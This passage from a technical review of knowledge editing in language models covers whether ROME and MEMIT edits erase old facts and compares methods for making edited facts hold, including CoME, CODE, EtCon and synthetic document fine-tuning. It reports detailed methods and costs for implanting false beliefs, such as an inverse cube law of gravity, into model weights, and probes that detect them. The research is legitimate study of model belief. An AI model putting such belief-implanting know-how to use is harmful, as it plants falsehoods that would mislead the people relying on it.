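| GPT-2 XL | 94.5 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-J | 80.0 | 2.3 | 17.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.0 | 6.5 | 13.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.9 | 26.1 | 11.0 |

The figures are slightly optimistic because they use the number of deleted pieces that worked best for each model on these same edits. They also measure only whether the next token matches the original output, which may not be factually correct. But the method is never given an old answer, so it can't have learned which answers are common. Whatever produced the original output must still have been in the model. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) went further in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, reversing chosen edits while largely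 preserving others.

For many ROME edits, then, the claim that the weights no longer carry the old fact is very probably false.

### When the edit fades and the old answer stays away

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that the old answer usually doesn't return as an edit wears off. One might expect it to return if the edit only covered up the old fact. They chose 50 facts for which the model's top answer was correct and led the next by at least 10 percentage points. They then edited these facts, trained the model on unrelated data, and checked how many edits survived. For comparison, they tracked 100 unedited facts that the model answered equally well.

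After instruction training on Llama-3-8B, the new answer survived for 37% of the facts edited with ROME and 63% of those edited by fine-tuning a single layer. Accuracy on unedited facts had fallen from 100% to about 80% during editing, and the later training barely changed it, leaving it at 82% to 83%. With MALMEN, a hypernetwork method, about 82% of both edited and unedited facts survived.

In GPT-2 XL, Wen and Zhang also tracked what replaced the ROME edits during training on web text. One edit changed the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple:

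| Stage | Three most probable answers |
|---|---|
| Before the edit | Microsoft 25.8%, Nokia 20.1%, "the" 10.7% |
| After the edit | Apple 99.2%, Nokia 0.4%, Google 0.1% |
| After two passes of further training | Intel 24.7%, Nokia 14.7%, Google 8% |

On average over the 50 edits, the new answer quickly became less likely and related terms took its place, while the old answer stayed unlikely. Wen and Zhang infer that ROME is good at erasing the old fact.

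That inference is hard to reconcile with the reversal results, in which GPT-2 XL's original output returned for over 94% of ROME edits. After further training, the edit may be too weak to make Apple the top answer but still strong enough to suppress Microsoft. The training data could also have contributed. Wen and Zhang removed all text that contained the old answer, to avoid teaching the model anything about the edited facts. The model may therefore have seen plenty of text about Intel and none about Microsoft. Deleting the largest components of the edited matrix after the further training would show whether the old answer was still there.

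Whatever the explanation, the Windows Mobile example ends in disruption without replacement, as the Laurent Cars edit did.

### Edits that ignore the word "not"

Other evidence suggests that an edit may tie the new answer to the subject's name without changing the underlying fact. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested nine locate-then-edit methods on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 2,000 edits per dataset. When an edit changed Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, they also asked the model to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not".

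On CounterFact, the edited Llama models completed these negated sentences with the new answer in 67% to 77% of cases, compared with 96% to 98% for ordinary sentences. On zsRE the rate was 83% to 89%. It was only 4% to 8% on WikiCounterfact, one of the four datasets on which Liu and colleagues describe a complete collapse.

The test is also ambiguous. Darrieux's mother tongue is French, so "is not English" would be a correct completion for a model that still held the old fact. The unedited models may also handle negation badly, but Liu and colleagues don't report those models' scores.

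The reverse experiment is more convincing. When Llama models were edited to say that a fact was false, such as that Darrieux's mother tongue is *not* English, they still gave the negated answer (here, "English") to the plain question in 76% to 86% of CounterFact cases. These edits evidently linked a name to a word, largely regardless of the sentence between them.

Liu and colleagues also asked models to judge the new facts true or false. After MEMIT edits on CounterFact, Qwen gave the new answer to 93% of direct prompts but judged only 37% of the corresponding statements true. For Llama the figures were 98% and 65%. This gap would make sense if the edit left the old fact intact elsewhere in the model. But a model that rejects the edited statement "Her mother tongue is English" wouldn't necessarily answer "French" if asked, so these results don't show whether the old answer is hidden or gone.

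### What this means for failed edits

Nearly all the recovery experiments began with edits that had made the model give the new answer to the trained prompt. An edit that disrupts the old fact without replacing it may leave the weights in a different state, and the results of a recovery experiment would probably depend on how the edit failed.

An edit may push the old answer below a rival on reworded questions but be too weak to lift the new answer above that rival. In that case, the old fact should be at least as recoverable as after a successful edit, because the suppression is of the same kind but weaker. But if a high learning rate badly damaged much of the model, as may have happened in Ngugi's direct baselines, the problem would be spread across many weights, and removing a few pieces of a matrix would probably not bring the old answer back.

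The training method matters too. The mask, the prefix and the deletion of large pieces all worked on models edited with locate-then-edit methods, which make concentrated changes to one or a few layers. LoRA and IA³ usually spread their changes over many layers. Detaching a LoRA adapter restores the original model exactly, but only because the original weights were kept, so it isn't evidence about what the edited model contains.

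The recovery experiments also show that weakening one answer doesn't automatically restore the other. When Youssef and colleagues removed the edits from GPT-J, the model gave neither the original output nor the new answer on about 18% of the prompts. When Xie and colleagues switched off the heads that promoted the old answer, third answers gained more than the new one in most cases. A model that gives neither answer may therefore still hold the old fact.

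A direct test would use facts that the model knew reliably before editing, but for which it gave neither the old nor the new answer afterward. Researchers could try to recover the old answers with a method developed on other facts, and apply the same method to a model that had never learned those facts. If the method recovered many more answers from the edited model, the old facts would still be in its weights. If it did equally badly on both models, the edits might have erased the facts, or the method might be too weak to find them.

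## Which training methods make the new fact take hold?

Training on varied text has the best support. A model trained on many different texts about a new fact can use that fact far better than one trained on the same sentence repeatedly. Training on replies the model writes itself also raised success a great deal at 7 and 8 billion parameters, while removing the old answer first seems to add only a little. Adapter boosting addresses a different cause of failure by strengthening an edit that is too weak to overcome the prior margin.

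### Removing the old answer

Two-stage IA³ training first taught Phi-3-mini to say it wasn't sure instead of naming Meta AI, then taught it to name Google. The first stage alone would have caused disruption without replacement. Gradient ascent would usually do the same, because it mostly raises the probability of rival answers that were already likely.

Jung, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *CoME*, avoid this intermediate state by making both changes in one edit. Their method extends MEMIT and the related PMET. For each fact, these methods compute a vector δ that makes the new answer likely when added to the model's internal state h. CoME also computes a vector δ′ that does the same for the old answer. Both vectors probably contain something that helps the model respond to this kind of question, so subtracting all of δ′ could hurt the new answer too. CoME therefore estimates the shared part,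 δ″, by projecting δ′ onto the direction halfway between the two vectors. The new target state is

z′ = h + δ − α(δ′ − δ″)

with α = 0.1. CoME applies the subtraction only to the fifth of the vector's entries where it is largest.

This is a very mild kind of removal. Let a and b be vectors of length one that point in the directions of δ and δ′. After the projection, δ′ − δ″ equals half the length of δ′ times (b − a), so before the restriction to the largest entries, the subtraction amounts to adding

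(α/2) |δ′| (a − b)

The state moves the same distance towards the new answer as it moves away from the old one, and with α = 0.1 each move is only a twentieth of the length of δ′. An edit like this is unlikely to leave the model without an answer, but it also can't change much.

The measured gains are small. The table shows scores without and with CoME after 10,000 CounterFact edits made together.

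| Method and model | New answer beats old, trained wording (%) | New answer beats old, reworded (%) | Similar subjects still right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, GPT-J (6 billion) | 98.9 → 99.4 | 88.6 → 91.1 | 73.7 → 73.2 |
| PMET, GPT-J | 99.5 → 99.8 | 92.8 → 95.3 | 71.4 → 70.3 |
| MEMIT, Llama-3 (8 billion) | 94.9 → 95.7 | 90.5 → 91.3 | 59.6 → 59.0 |
| PMET, Llama-3 | 90.5 → 92.4 | 79.2 → 83.6 | 75.3 → 73.3 |

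Even these gains may be overstated, because lowering the old answer's probability raises CounterFact scores even if a third answer is more likely than either. The ablations don't show how much the removal contributes. Leaving out δ′ reduced success on reworded prompts from 91.1% to 88.6% with MEMIT on GPT-J, but increased it from 95.3% to 96.6% with PMET. None of the ablations tested removal alone.

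Jung and colleagues also tested F-Learning, an earlier method that fine-tunes a model to forget the old answers and then fine-tunes it on the new ones. On the trained questions, it scored 1.5 to 6.6 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning in all four combinations of model and benchmark. But on CounterFact the new answer still beat the old one in only 25% to 31% of cases. Switching from fine-tuning to MEMIT helped far more than adding the forgetting step.

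### One sentence or many

Varying the wording should keep training from stalling once the model has learned a single sentence, because each wording it still gets wrong adds to the gradient.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, compared two training methods on invented facts, such as "a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C". One set of LoRA runs repeated the fact in two fixed formats. The other used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences of the fact and contrasts with the rule it breaks.

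The test questions were new to the model, and some required it to apply the fact, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. The strict score required the right conclusion, while the lenient score also accepted a reply that only stated the relevant fact. Just after training on a single fact, models trained on repeated statements scored 26 to 28 points higher on the lenient score than on the strict one. The gap was 3 to 4 points for models trained on varied examples. This held for LoRA on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B and for full fine-tuning of Qwen3-4B.

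Training on the repeated statement for 192 steps instead of 24 did not consistently improve the model's answers to questions that required it to apply the fact. But training for 192 steps on 24 different recall questions and restatements narrowed the gap from 27.4 to 5.4 points. Varied wording was therefore enough to make the fact more usable, even though none of the 24 examples showed it being applied.

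The difference grew when O'Neill and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B twenty facts in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before the next fact. After the twentieth, the model trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts, compared with 46% for the model trained on varied examples. With a second set of facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

In a further experiment, O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact, then ten more, and chose the type of training separately for the first fact and the later ones. The results suggest that varied examples help for some reason other than fixing a fact more firmly in the model.

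| Accuracy on the first fact (%) | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| First fact repeated | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| First fact varied | 7.8 | 44.2 |

How well the first fact survived depended on how the model learned the later facts, while how it learned the first fact made no clear difference. The main benefit of varied text here was therefore that each new edit did less damage to earlier ones. This may be partly because training on one repeated sentence changed the weights more than the same number of steps on varied examples. A penalty that reduced the overlap between successive LoRA updates hardly helped. Accuracy on questions requiring application or inference was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it.

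The model kept traces of facts it could no longer use. Across three runs with repeated statements, it failed every question about an earlier fact in 54 cases. In these cases, a median of 69% of the original rise in the statement's log probability survived. Of the 327 wrong replies, 225 contained material from a fact taught later. The new answer from one edit was competing with the answer from another, as Ren's thesis suggested could happen. The surviving probability doesn't show that the lost answers are recoverable, because it was measured on only one sentence per fact and O'Neill and colleagues did not try to recover the answers.

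This evidence applies only partly to conflicting edits. O'Neill and colleagues describe most of their facts as conflicting with world knowledge, and the unedited model answered 4% of the questions correctly. But that low score shows only that the model didn't know the new answers. For example, one fact says that Zorvathine melts when it cools. This contradicts a general rule about melting, but the model had no earlier answer about Zorvathine to replace.

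### Thousands of documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning uses much more varied training text. Slocum and colleagues used it to install 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, they trained a LoRA adapter on 40,000 generated documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. Every generated document began with a tag that the model was not trained to predict. Without the tag and the web pages, the trained model brought up the false fact in reply to unrelated questions.

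The facts fell into four groups, from most to least plausible.

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

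Slocum and colleagues first tested whether a model would use the new fact when nobody mentioned it. For instance, they taught one model that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, then asked it to write code for a smart oven, explain bakery safety rules and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Next they challenged the belief by telling the model that its recent training had contained something false, asking it to find errors in a text that stated the new fact, and having another model argue against the fact for four turns. Finally, they used probes to check whether the model's activations represented the new fact as true.

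The documents worked well on most of these tests except for the egregious errors. A persuasive system prompt also led the model to use the new fact, but the model often abandoned it when challenged. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often installing one detail or consequence of a fact without the rest. It was at some disadvantage in this comparison because it edits single subject–relation–object facts, so Slocum and colleagues had to break each multi-paragraph description into separate one-sentence edits.

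Longer reasoning did not bring back the old answer either. Slocum and colleagues installed six facts in Qwen3-32B and varied how long it reasoned before replying, up to 1,200 tokens, with no consistent effect. One reply described 350 °F as common advice but still gave 450 °F as the answer.

Training failed mainly on the egregiously false facts. Like Claude 3.5 Haiku in the earlier study, the model trained on the inverse cube law applied it in physics problems but labelled it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. An ordinary truth probe classified most of the other installed facts as true and the original versions as false, but it classified the egregious ones as true much less often.

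In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues installed 20 true and 20 false facts in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and trained probes to tell them apart, testing each probe on a fact left out of its training. The probes identified all the false facts except the events dated after the model's training data ended and three of the five earlier events. This doesn't prove that the model represented the identified facts as false, because the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probes may have detected a trace of that.

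These results are also some of the best evidence that entrenchment still matters after heavy training. Before training, Slocum and colleagues measured the probability each model gave the false option in a multiple-choice question relative to the true one, which is similar to the prior margin. Across the 24 facts, this measure explained about 60% of the variation in success on most tests. The model's own rating of each fact's plausibility predicted success less well.

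Slocum and colleagues discarded replies that did not clearly match either the true or the false version, so these replies did not lower a model's score. The scoring could therefore have hidden disruption, as in Wang and colleagues' study.

Variety again mattered more than the amount of text. With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, using more document types barely changed the answers to direct questions but greatly improved results on the indirect tests. Training also worked better when the documents stated the fact plainly and agreed with one another. Realism mattered much less, and attributing the claims to well-known institutions made no difference.

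### Giving the model a reason for the change

An edited model sometimes gives the new answer and then retracts it in the same reply. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this self-refutation in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*. When they edited Llama-3.1-8B with five existing methods, self-refutation occurred in 4% to 29% of cases on direct questions.

They also placed the new answer at the start of an unedited Qwen2.5-7B's reply and let the model continue. On their full set of questions, the model went on to contradict the answer 95.6% of the time. When the prompt included a story explaining the change, such as a diplomatic agreement to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the rate fell to 6.6%.

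Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude too much when they take the 95.6% contradiction rate as proof that installing bare facts is flawed whatever the method. The unedited model still held the old fact at full strength, so it predictably disagreed with words somebody else had put in its reply. An edit to the weights can change what the model writes after the new answer as well as the answer itself. The fall to 6.6% is more useful, because it shows that a model contradicts a new answer much less when it has a reason for the change.

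Their method, CODE, trains that reason into the weights in two stages. In the first stage, the original model reads the story in its prompt and writes several chains of reasoning. CODE keeps the chain that makes the new answer most probable and trains a copy of the model to produce it without the story. In the second stage, the copy writes its own replies, again without the story, and training moves its probabilities at each token towards those of the original model with the story in its prompt. The copy therefore learns to continue from its own partial replies, which ordinary fine-tuning never requires.

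The table shows results on two-step questions from MQuAKE-CF-v2. "Steps" is accuracy on the individual facts in a chain, "chain" is accuracy on the whole question, and "refuted" is the self-refutation rate.

| Method (%) | Llama-3.1-8B: steps | Chain | Refuted | Qwen2.5-7B: steps | Chain | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 36.5 | 10.3 | 24.2 | 50.0 | 31.3 | 29.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 41.9 | 14.0 | 29.4 | 33.8 | 31.3 | 30.8 |
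| CODE without the story | 36.9 | 14.8 | 22.7 | 71.0 | 62.0 | 54.4 |
| CODE without the second stage | 20.7 | 5.0 | 21.3 | 27.9 | 11.0 | 11.1 |
| Full CODE | 85.2 | 67.0 | 6.5 | 89.2 | 75.3 | 5.8 |

The story helped the two models in different ways. Without it, Qwen still learned many of the new facts but contradicted them more than half the time, while Llama mostly failed to use them. Both models needed the second stage.

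CaKE, which trains on additional multi-step examples, answered 87.8% of the two-step questions correctly on Qwen, compared with 77.3% for CODE with similar extra data. But CaKE's self-refutation rate was 28.6%, compared with 2.2% for CODE.

A model trained on a story about a new fact also learns the rest of the story. When Li, Zhang and colleagues asked the edited models why a counterfactual change had happened, the models gave the intended explanation for 66% to 87% of successful edits. For a real update, the explanation can be true as well, but a researcher who installs a false fact on purpose has to keep track of several more false beliefs in the model.

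In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) used a similar idea on much larger models, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B. They turned each new fact into a short news report and generated questions that used the fact as one step. If McDonald's had a new chief executive, for example, a question might ask for the slogan of the company that person leads. They then trained a copy of the model, which did not see the report, to imitate the original model, which had the report in its prompt.

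Their results show that an edit can fail badly once a model starts to reason. On 341 counterfactual facts, Qwen3-32B edited with AlphaEdit gave the new answer to 97.6% of direct questions when it answered at once, but to only 35.5% when it reasoned first. When the story method trained only on final answers, reasoning first lowered success from 98.6% to 72.3%. In one reply, the model recalled the new fact that Harry Kendall Thaw had married Vishal Bhardwaj, called it fictional and went back to its original knowledge. Training on the reasoning as well raised success to 97.9%.

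Stories also worked better than bare statements in every comparison that Gao and colleagues plotted, possibly because the bare statements taught the copy to treat the new fact as an instruction for one conversation. In the training data, the original model sometimes responded to a bare statement by writing that it had to accept the user's claim despite the conflict with real-world knowledge.

However, ordinary fine-tuning on many rewordings of the direct question was slightly better at getting the model to state the fact, reaching 99.3% even when the model reasoned first. It was much worse at getting the model to use the fact, scoring 27.1% on multi-step questions compared with 83.0% for the full story method. A story may therefore be unnecessary if the model only needs to give the new answer to a direct question.

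### Rewarding the model's own replies

An edit can make the new answer more probable, but the model may still not give that answer in its replies. In *EtCon*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat this as a separate problem that needs a second round of training, which they call consolidation.

The first stage of EtCon is designed to limit how much the model changes. It changes one matrix in each of five feed-forward blocks and trains on the model's own reasoning, with the new answer inserted at the end. A token's gradient becomes zero once its probability reaches 1.6 times its probability in a reference copy of the model. A token that starts at 0.1% therefore stops receiving a gradient at 0.16%, until the method updates the reference copy.

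The second stage uses reinforcement learning. For each question, the model writes eight replies, and training makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely. Most of the score depends on whether the final answer matches the new fact. The rest depends on whether the reply has the right format, contains nothing extra, and gives reasoning that agrees with the answer.

After 1,000 CounterFact edits made one after another on Llama-3-8B, the first stage alone succeeded on 3.3% of the trained questions. Consolidation raised this to 67.1%, and success on reworded questions was 53.4%.

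Such a weak edit can be enough because of how the reward works. If all eight replies miss the new answer, they get the same accuracy score, and the model learns nothing from that part of the reward. A new answer with a 0.1% chance of appearing in each reply turns up in fewer than 1% of groups of eight, but one with a 5% chance turns up in about a third of them. The first stage may therefore only need to make the new answer appear occasionally. This is an inference, but the study's zsRE results are consistent with it. Consolidation raised the unedited model's score only from 2.8% to 5.2%, but it raised the score of the model fine-tuned with FT-M from 16.6% to 62.9%.

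The reward has to penalise replies that give the new answer but also the old one. Without the part of the reward for clean replies, the model sometimes gave both answers, and success on reworded questions fell from 53.4% to 22.4%. Without the part for consistency, the model often gave the new answer and then changed it back to the old one. For example, one reply gave the United States as the country of citizenship of Fernando Santos, the footballer and coach, then added that the right answer was Portugal.

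EtCon's lead over other methods depends partly on how well those methods hold up over 1,000 consecutive edits. On Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaEdit scored zero on the CounterFact edits, while EtCon scored 59.6%. On Llama-3-8B, where AlphaEdit had not collapsed, AlphaEdit scored 61.0%, only about 6 points below EtCon. Consolidation could not restore a model that had already collapsed.

### Costs and gaps in the tests

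The studies used different facts, models and scoring, so the methods can't be ranked by their success rates. The table compares what each method needs and where it remains untested.

| Method | Models tested | Strongly held facts | Data and computing per fact | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoME | 6 and 8 billion | Not tested separately | One extra vector to compute | 0.5 to 2 points more on similar CounterFact subjects |
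| Varied examples | 4 and 8 billion | Not tested | 24 examples | General score fell from 81.0% to 62.3% after 20 facts |
| Synthetic documents | Mainly 70 billion, with single tests at 8 and 32 billion | Tested, with the weakest results there | 40,000 documents, about $80 | Not covered by the tests of belief |
| CODE | 7 and 8 billion | Not tested separately | A story and 55 to 569 seconds on one GPU | Under 0.4 points on MMLU after 90 edits |
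| Background stories | 32 and 70 billion | Tested only in part | About 30 questions and 0.26 GPU hours | Neighbouring facts fell from 96.5% to 87.1% |
| EtCon | 7 and 8 billion | Not tested separately | Roughly 3 GPU minutes | Locality fell from 31.8% to 24.2% after 1,000 edits |

The EtCon time is an estimate based on the reported training speed on eight GPUs, divided across 1,000 facts. The background-story figures are for Qwen3-32B on MQuAKE-CF.

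Gao and colleagues only partly tested strongly held facts, because of how they chose their questions. They kept multi-step questions that both models could answer before the edit, so the models held relevant old knowledge. But they removed every edit to a country's capital or continent as too implausible. This would have excluded the claim that France moved its capital to Lyon, which Cheng and colleagues classed as a deep conflict.

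Slocum and colleagues found that the more plausible false facts took hold with 2,000 to 10,000 synthetic documents, while belief in egregious ones kept rising up to 40,000. Using a cheaper model to write the documents cut the price from about $80 to $16 per fact. Repeating a smaller set of documents also worked for plausible facts, but for one egregious fact, belief was only 50% with 2,000 repeated documents, compared with 80% with 40,000 different ones.

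The drop in general score after training on varied examples is the most worrying result for small models, because this was the better of the two training conditions and involved only twenty facts. The score covers 100 questions testing mathematics, knowledge and the ability to follow formats. O'Neill and colleagues trained on each new fact without mixing in unrelated text, so adding some might reduce the drop.

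Li, Zhang and colleagues measured CODE's near-perfect score for preserving general ability after 90 plausible real-world updates, an easier case than the counterfactual edits in their main results. AlphaEdit also left MMLU scores almost unchanged after the same updates, and MMLU does not test the facts closest to each edit.
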